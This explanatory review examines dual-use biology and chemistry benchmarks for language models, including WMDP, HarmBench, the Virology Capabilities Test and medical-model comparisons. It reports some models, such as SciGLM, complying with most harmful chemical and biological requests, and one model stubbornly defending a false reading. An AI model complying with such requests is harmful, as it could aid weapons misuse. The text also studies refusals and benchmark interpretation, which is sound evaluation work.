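To test whether models would share what they know, which WMDP doesn't measure, Herron and colleagues used part of HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, and recorded how often each model complied. In the chemical and biological category, o4-mini complied with none of the requests. SciGLM complied with 91.96%, although it scored only 47.90% on WMDP's biology questions, or 61.41% when given examples.

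The number of requests was small, apparently 28. Herron and colleagues report a standard deviation of 18.90 points beside Claude's 3.57%. If exactly one reply out of *n* complies, the standard deviation is 1/√*n*, so *n* is 28, and one in 28 is 3.57%. SciGLM's figure fits 103 compliant replies out of 112, from four runs through the same 28 requests. Repeating the requests shows how consistent the model is, but it doesn't test new kinds of request.

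A model that complied with none of the 28 requests could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 12%. The difference between Claude and Scout, one request versus four, could easily be chance, but the difference between o4-mini and SciGLM is far too large to be chance.

Safety training probably explains the low rates of o4-mini and Claude, as Herron and colleagues also suggest. OpenAI rebuilt its safety training data for o4-mini, adding new examples of requests about biological threats that the model should refuse. A model can learn a lot of chemistry from papers and textbooks without learning to refuse requests.

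Recognising a problem doesn't seem to be enough to make a model refuse, either. In the study's ethics test, SciGLM correctly judged whether dual-use research scenarios were ethical 78.92% of the time. It still complied with nearly every request in the chemical and biological category.

The general models were not safer in every category. Scout complied with 52.78% of cybercrime requests and Claude with 40.74%, compared with 16.67% each for FORGE and Galactica and 6.48% for Darwin1.5. Herron and colleagues suggest that Darwin1.5 and Galactica may know too little about the subject. If so, a low compliance rate can reflect a lack of ability as well as refusal, and Darwin1.5's 14.29% in the chemical and biological category may not be a sign of good safety training.

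Compliance also doesn't show that the reply would be useful. A model that answers every request but knows little may mostly produce mistakes, which could hinder a user who can't tell good advice from bad. SciGLM's results are worrying evidence about its safeguards, but they don't show that it would provide more uplift than a search engine.

### Is a lower score safer?

Herron and colleagues state that lower scores on both WMDP and HarmBench indicate safer models. They describe the low WMDP scores of Darwin1.5 and FORGE as "suggesting reduced potential for misuse in high-risk domains". But FORGE complied with 69.64% of HarmBench's chemical and biological requests, more than any model except SciGLM. The two tests rank the models in nearly opposite orders. On WMDP's biology questions, FORGE looks safest and o4-mini most dangerous, while on the HarmBench requests o4-mini looks safest.

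The argument for unlearning also supports their reading, especially for open models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals but can't extract knowledge it never had. However, tests of unlearning give one model the same prompts before and after a change, so a drop in the score has few possible causes. FORGE and o4-mini differ in almost every way, and a low score may come from unreadable answers.

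Treating low scores as evidence of safety also favours models that are bad at science. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that about half of the safety benchmarks it covers are closely tied to general capability or computing power, and that scores for weaponisation risk get worse as models become more capable. FORGE scored 14.89% on SciQ, a science exam with no hazardous content, which suggests that its low WMDP score has little to do with hazardous knowledge in particular.

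A safeguard can also lower the score without changing what the model knows. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes SciGuard, a system that surrounds a model with risk controls. A later version of the paper added a WMDP test in which a prompt tells the model to answer at random if a question might involve anything hazardous. Accuracy on the chemistry questions fell, which the paper presents as stronger resistance to misuse. That may well be true for people who can only reach the model through SciGuard, but anyone who can remove the prompt can still access the knowledge.

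More recent reports interpret scores more carefully. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, notes that higher accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions doesn't by itself show that a model can help with chemical weapons, and that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation. The same caution should apply to low scores, at least until the tester has ruled out refusals and formatting errors.

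### What the comparison leaves mixed together

Herron and colleagues conclude that general models may currently serve scientists better than science-tuned ones. For these seven models that is sound practical advice, since the general ones did better on most tests even with imperfect elicitation. But the two groups differ in too many other ways for the study to show that scientific training adds little knowledge or makes models less safe.

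The models differ in size: SciGLM has 6 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion. They differ even more in training data. FORGE was trained on 257 billion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion, roughly 150 times as many. The science-tuned models are also older designs, Galactica by a little over two years, and methods for training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests improved a great deal in that time. Only the general group includes models trained to reason before answering.

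The scientific training varied too, and much of it had little to do with WMDP's subjects. SciGLM's extra training was in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and Darwin1.5's was in materials science and chemistry. Neither model specialised in biology, yet Darwin1.5 scored 37.45% on WMDP's biology questions and only 15.99%, which is below chance, on the chemistry ones. Given its training, a lack of exposure to chemistry is unlikely to explain the low chemistry score.

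Herron and colleagues attribute the general models' advantage to their extensive initial training and the later training that shapes their behaviour. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if size or age were responsible. Isolating the effect of scientific training on a model's knowledge would require comparing models that differ only in that training, for example by giving Darwin1.5 and the LLaMA-7B model it was built on the same questions in a format both can answer.

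## Specialised models compared with the general models they were built from

Developers usually make a science-tuned model by taking a general model, called the base model, and continuing its training on text from one field. As in the original training, the model predicts the next token of a text, such as a research article, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. Some developers also train the model to reply, using conversations or questions with answers. The tuned model and its base model have the same size and design and share all their earlier training, so any difference in their scores must come from the additional training, the way the testers ran the test, or chance. Comparing them avoids the differences in size, age and data that made SciTrust 2.0 hard to interpret.

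Most comparisons between specialised models and the general models they were built from are in medicine, where open specialised models and exam questions are plentiful. These comparisons test whether further training on biomedical papers increases a model's knowledge, but they don't measure dual-use knowledge.

### Ten medical models

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models with their base models on 22 text datasets. The medical models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were built from versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Most of the datasets contain exam-style knowledge questions. Eight contain questions about clinical notes, such as whether a patient has asthma or what an abbreviation stands for.

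Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score a good deal, so Jeong and colleagues chose the prompts separately for each model. For tests with three worked examples, they tried 11 question layouts with 10 sets of examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations did best on a separate set of questions. For zero-shot tests, which include no worked examples, they varied only the layout.

They then checked whether each difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, each as large as the original test and with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference on each sample. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of these differences lay entirely above zero, a loss if it lay entirely below, and a tie otherwise.

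| Questions | Condition | Comparisons | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | zero-shot | 89 | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | three examples | 89 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes | zero-shot | 75 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | three examples | 30 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge | both models trained on the task | 26 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
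| Clinical notes | both models trained on the task | 75 | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes when given three examples, losing 56.7% of only 30 comparisons. The sample was small because the notes in five of the eight datasets were too long to leave room for examples. Two of the remaining three datasets are about abbreviations. This result is good evidence that medical training doesn't reliably help, but a poor estimate of how often it makes models worse.

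The knowledge questions are closer to what dual-use benchmarks measure. In the zero-shot test, the medical models beat the general models they were built from in 8 of 89 comparisons and lost in 31. If the two models in each pair were equally good, chance would produce about two wins and two losses, so chance is unlikely to explain the losses.

Many of the specialised models' losses to their general base models seem to come from the answer format. Jeong and colleagues repeated the tests while forcing each model to choose one of the answer letters. Losses on the zero-shot knowledge questions fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B had lost on all eight clinical-note datasets, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When it had to pick a letter, it won on half of them. The additional training, or a poor match between model and prompt,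 had apparently hurt its ability to answer in the expected form more than its knowledge.

Some of the ties could also be small gains, because nine of the 13 knowledge datasets are MMLU subjects with between 100 and 310 questions each. A gain of one or two points on a test of that size is a few questions, and the analysis would almost always record it as a tie.

Training on medical text probably did produce a small gain. Jeong and colleagues also further trained both models in each pair on a dataset's own practice questions and retested them. On the knowledge questions, the medical models scored 1.6 points higher on average than their base models, and none was significantly worse. These tests left out the small MMLU sets, which made small differences easier to detect. The medical text evidently helped the models, but only a little on exams and hardly at all on clinical notes.

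Jeong and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the general models had probably already been trained on much of the same material. Nearly all the medical models were trained mainly on articles from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and the collections commonly used to train general models often include PubMed articles. Consistent with this, the medical models built on Llama 3 tended to gain less than those built on the older Llama 2.

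### How a comparison can favour the specialised model

These results conflict with the claims of many developers of medical models. Jeong and colleagues show how ordinary testing choices could produce those developers' more favourable results.

Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical model built on Llama-2-70B, shows how prompt format can change the result of such a comparison. On one set of clinical questions, the medical model did best when the word "Question" was surrounded by asterisks and followed by an equals sign, while the base model did best with hash marks and a colon. The instructions and questions were identical. With three examples in the prompt and prompts chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel won on none of 11 knowledge datasets and lost on four. When both models used the prompts that suited Clinical-Camel, it won on six and lost on none.

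Without a significance test, the higher score always wins, so two equally good models will each win about half the time. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that also takes images as input, won on one of eight datasets with the test and on five without it. Five of the eight datasets had only 25 questions each.

Together, the two shortcuts raised the medical models' win rate on zero-shot knowledge questions from 9.0% (8 comparisons) to 74.2% (66 comparisons). Jeong and colleagues report that none of the nine papers that introduced the models they studied tested for statistical significance, and three did not compare the model with its base model.

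A tester could make the same mistake in reverse during a safety assessment. If they chose prompts that suited the base model and reused them on the specialised version, they might conclude that the specialised model had less knowledge when it only needed a different prompt layout.

### Small and large models on new cases

Models may also have seen familiar exam questions in training, and developers may keep whichever version of a model scores best on them. *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tests that were unlikely to have been part of the medical models' training. These included 140 case challenges from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The study's preprint, *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior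 to Generalist Models* (2024), gives the full scores. The table shows five of the model pairs.

| Medical model | General model compared | JAMA: medical / general (%) | NEJM: medical / general (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.4 / 65.0 | 74.1 / 74.6 |
| Med42-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 52.9 / 45.7 | 56.5 / 43.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9 / 57.1 | 30.0 / 64.3 |
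| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.9 / 52.1 | 37.2 / 46.4 |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 53.6 / 52.1 | 46.7 / 46.4 |

OpenBioLLM-70B answered two more questions correctly than its base model on the JAMA cases and two fewer on the NEJM cases. The smaller version scored 39 points below its base model on the JAMA cases and 34 points below on the NEJM cases. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that a large model's parameters may change less during the extra training, so it loses less of what it learned before. They say their data can't show whether this is the reason.

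Part of the contrast may come from which general models were used for comparison. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B is built on the plain version of Llama-3-8B, which lacks Meta's training in following instructions, and BioMistral-7B is built on version 0.1 of Mistral's model. Dorfner and colleagues compared both with better-trained relatives of their base models, whereas the 70-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM was compared with its actual base model.

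The result for BioMistral-7B changes when it is compared with version 0.1, the model it was built from. It won on 4 of the 13 knowledge datasets zero-shot and on 6 with three examples, and it lost on none. It was the only medical model in that study to come out ahead in both conditions. OpenBioLLM-8B did badly either way, with no wins and seven losses zero-shot against its own base model.

A specialised model can also match a general model on exam-like cases but do worse on other tasks. Dorfner and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when a long fictional patient record did not contain the answer to a question. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 91.7 and OpenBioLLM-70B scored 62.9, although the two were level on the journal cases. The paper's journal version also reports that the medical models invented information more often.

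In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 biomedical models with their base models on six clinical tasks and found that 11 performed worse. They note that earlier reports of gains had relied mainly on multiple-choice tests. The team shares two members with Dorfner's, so their results are not entirely independent. Still, the results agree with Jeong and colleagues' conclusion that gains on exam questions don't carry over well to clinical work.

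### Genes

Training on medical articles may not help models with some kinds of biology. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes, such as a gene's full name, its location and the tissues where it is active. They found no consistent advantage for biomedical models. Their explanation is that papers and clinical notes rarely include the detailed gene records found in databases, so training on such text teaches a model little about most genes.

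On the seven tasks for which both models have scores, MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 44.9, compared with 47.75 for the general model. MedGemma was ahead on three of the seven. The gap in overall scores is 6.4 points rather than 2.9 because MedGemma's overall score of 41.32 includes a hard eighth task, on which it got 16.26 and Gemma has no score.

BioMistral-7B and Mistral-7B scored almost the same overall, at 33.58 and 34.01, but their strengths differed. BioMistral was 18 points worse at giving genes' full names and 14 points better at listing where genes are active. It also had the third-highest score of all 27 models for summarising what a gene does, just behind GPT-4 Turbo and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. That score only measures how closely a summary resembles a reference text, and BioMistral's training on research articles may have taught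 it the expected style. Even so, gains and losses from specialisation can cancel out in an overall average, and someone assessing a particular risk would want to know about both.

### Chemistry and laboratory results

Specialised chemistry models appear to do better, though the evidence is weaker because it doesn't compare them with their base models. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tested models on school chemistry at four levels of difficulty. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a chemistry-tuned model, solved 41.3% of the hardest numerical problems, compared with 14.2% for Qwen3-14B, a general model of the same size. ChemDFM also scored higher at every other level and on the multiple-choice questions.

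Some of that lead may be another formatting problem. Qwen3-8B scored 13.8% on the hardest multiple-choice questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. At the second-easiest level, Qwen3-32B scored 46.8%, while Falcon3 7B Instruct, a much smaller general model that Baranwal and Vyas tested in their main experiment, scored 94%. Qwen3-32B is unlikely to know only half as much school chemistry as Falcon3. Falcon3 also beat every chemistry-tuned model on the hardest multiple-choice questions, with 58% against 40.4% for the best of them. Whether chemistry training appears to help therefore depends heavily on the general model chosen for comparison.

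*HiSciBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a closer match, between the science-tuned S1-Base-Pro-32B and Qwen3-32B. S1-Base-Pro-32B averaged 59.2% and Qwen3-32B averaged 57.9% on 1,200 questions in six subjects. The science-tuned model was 4.9 points ahead in chemistry and 3.5 behind in biology. With 200 questions per subject, the margin of error on such a difference is nearly 10 points, so neither difference is good evidence of a real gap.

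Newer general models have a larger lead over science-tuned models on questions about experimental results. *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,116 questions in biology, chemistry and materials science that require a model to interpret data such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-tuned models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, while Intern-S2 Preview-397B, a recent science-tuned model, scored 29.0%.

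Han and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't isolate the effect of specialisation. All four science-tuned models belong to one series, Intern-S, and the general group includes the strongest commercial models. Misreading a figure was also the most common main cause of error for the typical model, so a low score may reflect difficulty reading figures more than a lack of scientific knowledge. Refusals also counted as errors. Some Claude models declined questions on how viruses interact with their hosts and on the structure of pathogens, so these models' scores are least informative on the topics closest to dual-use biology.

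### A specialised model from a leading developer

Most of the specialised models above are small by current standards, and many came from groups with modest resources. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes it as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and medical research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*, OpenAI fine-tuned it for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering, and at first offered it only to vetted companies. Since September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access through a trusted-access programme.

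OpenAI updated the model in June. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* says that the new version combines the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, a general model, with greater strength in medicinal chemistry and genomics. GPT-5.5 is therefore fairly close to a base model for comparison. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports that the new version outperformed GPT-5.5 and used 31% fewer tokens on genomics work.

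The size of the improvement depends on the measure. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind* page advertises a 53.7% increase in performance per token on GeneBench, a genomics test. Using 31% fewer tokens to reach the same score would alone produce an increase of about 45% (1/0.69 ≈ 1.45). If both figures describe the same comparison, the score itself rose by only about 6% in relative terms (1.537/1.45), and most of the gain came from using fewer tokens. The page also gives an 18.0% increase on a medicinal chemistry test.

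Greater efficiency saves money for a laboratory that pays by the token, but it doesn't show that the model knows more. These are also the developer's own results, on tests that suit the product. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so a lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't establish a lead over its newer general models. Still, GPT-Rosalind is the best reason not to conclude from the medical studies that specialisation never helps. A developer with a strong base model can train it to work through problems with scientific tools, which is different from training a small model on more PubMed articles.

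### Science models and dual-use risk

The label "science model" is a poor guide to what a model knows. Compared with their base models, BioMistral-7B scored higher on medical knowledge questions, OpenBioLLM-8B scored lower, and OpenBioLLM-70B scored about the same on the journal cases. Requiring extra dual-use testing only for models sold as scientific would miss the general models that often score higher. It would be worse to exempt science-tuned models because earlier ones scored poorly, since the next one may be built from a much stronger base model.

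Additional training is most likely to help when the base model lacks the knowledge being taught. The medical models gained little, probably because their base models had already been trained on much of the same literature. Their small gains are no evidence that specialist training would add equally little to a general model whose developer removed documents on dual-use biology from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Their filtered models were resistant to relearning this material through further training on related papers, but those models were small.

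The developer of a specialised model is usually well placed to test whether specialisation changed its dual-use capability, because it has the base model too. It can give both models the same dual-use questions, choose prompts for each, and count refusals and unreadable answers separately. If the specialised model scores higher, the base model's safety assessment no longer covers it. If it scores lower, the developer should require both models to choose an answer letter before treating the drop as lost knowledge, because many of the medical models' losses disappeared under that test.

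## The Virology Capabilities Test: questions about practical laboratory problems

Someone can read everything published about a laboratory technique and still fail at it without knowing why. Scientists often take such problems to a colleague who has seen them before. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio released in 2025, measures how well a language model can stand in for that colleague in virology, the study of viruses. SecureBio wanted to go beyond exam-style tests of recall.

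### Writing and filtering the questions

Each VCT question describes an experimental problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. The team found many of these virologists at a conference because the project was hard to explain in a cold email. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work.

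Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. They cover virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. It says VCT doesn't measure hazard as such, because the test covers only standard techniques that researchers use daily.

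The search filter removes easily searched questions of the kind WMDP includes, but it also makes the remaining questions unrepresentative of laboratory work. VCT includes only problems that searching failed to solve, and it doesn't measure how often people in a laboratory run into them. If a search would solve most laboratory problems, a model's practical advantage would be smaller than its VCT score suggests.

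### Full marks or nothing

SecureBio recommends the multiple-response format for VCT, with four to ten statements per question and no partial credit. *Beam Model Technical Report* writes the rule as

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where *N* is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question *i*, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The term in the sum is 1 if the sets match exactly and 0 otherwise.

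This rule is harsh. Five statements can be marked true or false in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so random marking succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets full credit on 0.8⁵, or 33%, of five-statement questions and only 11% of ten-statement questions.

The virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, which is not comparable to a score on a four-choice test, where random guessing would average 25%. If every question had five statements, all of which had to be judged correctly, and the judgements were independent, 22.1% would mean getting about 74% of the statements right. The best model in 2025 scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average. On the same assumptions, it would have got about 85% of the statements right, a much smaller advantage over the virologists.

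Those conversions are only illustrations, because statements about one experiment are related. If the experts had fully understood some questions and guessed at random on each statement in the rest, 22.1% would correspond to 60% of statements judged correctly. If they had misjudged exactly one statement in each question they failed, the figure would be 84%. The score is the same in both cases, although they differ a good deal in practice. Advice with one mistake might still rescue an experiment, or the mistake might ruin it.

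The format makes guessing nearly useless and defeats tricks like always picking the longest option, but the scoring software can still fail to read a model's answer. The standard software shows models a template in which a dollar sign marks the place for the chosen letters. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection, which makes the open model Beam, removes the dollar sign before scoring.

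### Experts in their own fields

A virologist who specializes in one method may know little about another. A baseline that included questions outside the experts' specialties would understate their ability, as xAI acknowledged about its WMDP baselines. SecureBio therefore had each virologist name their areas of expertise and answer only questions in those areas.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the number of experts as 36. OpenAI's o3, the best model when VCT was released, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on their own subsets of questions, which is consistent with 34 of 36. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of the experts. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before VCT.

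The percentages of experts beaten come from comparing the model with each expert on that expert's questions, so they can't be worked out from the overall scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 33.6% overall, more than the 30.8% of the expert at the 78th percentile, but it beat only 75% of the experts. This comparison is fairer than one between two averages but less precise, since a narrow specialist may have few questions to answer. SecureBio found that on World-Class Biology, another of its tests, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions in their own field.

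Specialists did poorly even on questions about their own methods. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. Models may do well because their training data contain the views of many experts, which brings their answers close to the collective view. If that is right, outscoring 94% of individual virologists is a weaker result than it sounds, because scientists can consult each other, and a small group might score far higher than 22.1%.

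A claim that a model "exceeds experts" can refer to different baselines. For VCT, Anthropic uses the experts' average score of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of individual experts. OpenAI also built a test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that has 60 four-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. For that test, OpenAI sets its threshold at 80%, the score experts get when only their most common answer to each question is counted. The companies attach different consequences to a model exceeding experts.

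### Scores in 2026

By 2026 the leading models scored well above the experts. The table combines SecureBio's results for o3 and GPT-5.5 with results from its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, OpenAI's September card and Reflection's November report.

| Model | Tested by | Version of VCT | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | SecureBio, 2025 | original, with images | 43.8 |
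| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | SecureBio, April 2026 | original, with images | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, June 2026 | with images | 47 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, June 2026 | with images | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | with images | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio, mid-2026 | not specified | about 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | original, with images | 55.8 |
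| GLM-5.2 | Reflection, November 2026 | second, text only | 56.4 |
| Beam | Reflection, November 2026 | second, text only | 52 |

Unlike the others, Reflection used VCT-V2, SecureBio's second version of the test, from July 2026. It has 279 questions, 107 of them text only. That is 43 fewer questions than the first version but six more text-only ones, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten some questions as well as removing others. Reflection tested only on the 107 text-only questions, on which experts had averaged 21.1%. This excludes every question that requires interpreting an image, one of the features that made VCT more practical than an ordinary exam.

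With 107 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 9 points either way. Reflection ranked Beam joint third of 13 models, 4.4 points behind GLM-5.2, but a different set of questions could easily have changed that order. Beam's 31-point lead over the experts is far too large for a different set of questions to have reversed it. Even the full test has a margin of about 5 points. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but a range that small can only describe how much the score varied when the model answered the same questions repeatedly.

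Refusals add a few more points of uncertainty. OpenAI counts them as errors in Astra's score of 55.8% and as correct answers in an upper bound of 63.1%, so the model must have refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those questions would give a score of about 60%. SecureBio excludes refusals, and got 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra, the highest VCT score it had seen at the time. The same model scored 57.7% on VCT-V2, so VCT-V2 doesn't seem to be much harder than the original test.

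The best scores have risen little since Mythos Preview's 57%. The remaining questions may simply be difficult, but the answer key may also be wrong or disputable in places, in which case even a perfect virologist would score below 100%. As early as 2025, SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, points out that once models outperform the best scientists, experts can no longer supply the correct answers. The group is working on tests in which models predict the results of new experiments, so that their answers can be checked against those results.

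SecureBio also built a similar but private test on more sensitive material, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT). It covers laboratory work and troubleshooting with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential for misuse. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert on matched questions. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored higher, from 48.3% to 61%. Beam scored highest, but only one point separated the top five on a test of 100 questions. The models' advantage over experts on written questions therefore appears to extend to the pathogens of most concern, at least when the models do not refuse to answer.

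SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 answered only a few, and those may not be typical. Reflection doesn't separate refusals from errors on VCT or HPCT, so its scores may understate the knowledge of models that refuse more often.

### LAB-Bench and other practical tests

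LAB-Bench, which Laurent, Janizek and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, is another attempt to test practical knowledge. It has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures, searching databases and correcting laboratory protocols. It is much broader than VCT and less concerned with dual-use methods. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model is given a published protocol with serious errors introduced, along with the result, and must identify how to fix the protocol. OpenAI converted 108 of these questions to a short-answer format, which makes them harder and more realistic.

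OpenAI also wrote its own test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each protocol. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on all four tests that OpenAI uses for practical laboratory knowledge.

| Test | Questions | Answer format | Expert threshold (%) | Astra (%) | Astra if refusals count as correct (%) |
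|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | multiple-response | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | short answer | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Gryphon Scientific test | 60 | four-choice | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | short answer | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra scored well above the threshold on VCT but below it on ProtocolQA, although both tests involve troubleshooting and both thresholds represent roughly the 80th percentile of experts. ProtocolQA uses published protocols, which should favour a model that has read the literature. Human experts may also find its errors easier to spot, which would raise the threshold. If Astra would have answered every refused question correctly, the 9-point gap would be within the margin of error. Even so, someone who had seen only the VCT result would probably have expected Astra to beat the experts on ProtocolQA too.

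The Gryphon result depends almost entirely on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so its score could be from 63%, if every refusal counts as wrong, to 90%, if every refusal counts as correct. The threshold lies between those two scores. On the 44 questions it answered, Astra scored 86%.

In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 models on eight tests, including VCT's text-only questions and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. On the VCT questions, the best score rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025, and o3 did about twice as well as the expert virologists. Some models also matched or beat experts on WMDP's biology questions and on LAB-Bench's questions about planning DNA cloning. Justen suspected errors in the older benchmarks, because scores on several had levelled off well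 below 100%.

SecureBio now publishes similar comparisons on a dashboard, using identical settings for every model, and reports that leading models have exceeded the human expert baselines. This makes it unlikely that VCT's result is due only to its particular questions. But in nearly all these tests, models answer written questions that experts prepared, so the tests could share a bias in the models' favour.

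### How much of the knowledge is tacit?

SecureBio presents VCT as an attempt to quantify tacit knowledge, the know-how that people seldom write down. It is odd for a language model to have such knowledge, since it learned mostly from text. SecureBio attributes it to models combining information scattered across papers, online forums and patents, which no individual expert has gathered in one place. On that account, much of what VCT measures has been written down but is very hard to find. The difference may not matter to a novice, who can't use advice they can't find.

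Written questions can't test other parts of practical skill, such as the manual skill to handle cells without damaging them or the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. In a VCT question, an experienced virologist has already recognised the problem, picked out the details that matter and often supplied a suitable image. The question also lists the possible explanations. A novice would have to do most of this alone, and might describe the wrong symptom or photograph the wrong thing. Participants in the British medical trial often left out necessary facts even about everyday illnesses.

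VCT also tests only a single exchange, as Cai notes. This could understate a model's usefulness, since a real user can answer follow-up questions and report back after trying a suggestion. It could also overstate the model's usefulness, because errors can build up over a long conversation. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on VCT. But when SecureBio's scientists talked with it, they found that it sometimes misread a publication and kept defending the false conclusion until someone pointed out the error, which a novice might never have noticed.

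SecureBio anticipates and partly accepts the objection that asking such detailed questions itself takes expertise. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where an expert would get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems that come next. This is plausible for a persistent beginner, but VCT includes no beginners and so does not test the prediction. A separate trial has since given novices some of these questions. Anthropic, by contrast, found that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes considerable expertise, and that performance drops quickly when the user guides the model badly.

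A small study in *Beam Model Technical Report* also suggests that people using a model with a high VCT score may still do poorly themselves. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan dangerous virology work on paper. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, which scored 50.5% on the text-only VCT questions. An expert marked the plans and gave 17 of them zero, though one person using Kimi K3 scored 56. Some of the zeros may reflect refusals, and the study doesn't measure uplift because it had no group working without AI.

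Donoughe thinks many people overrate tacit knowledge. Donoughe writes that scientists in SecureBio's studies tended to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. The VCT results fit the first two findings well, since specialists often missed the consensus in their own field. The third is harder to judge from a written test, because know-how that nobody could put into words would never have become a question. In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk.

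## RAND's analysis of benchmark questions: what saturated tests still reveal

A new model may score 91% on a test where its predecessor scored 90% because it has learned very little, or because the test had few questions left that the predecessor couldn't answer. The average looks the same in both cases. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in August, therefore examined individual questions to see what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities.

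RAND analyzed the benchmark questions using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, and a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. According to RAND's summary, many tasks are no longer informative, but some still separate one model from another, and models have recently gained most on difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Item response theory can show which tasks still separate models and where the gains are, but it can't establish the tasks' relevance to real-world risk, which remains theoretical.

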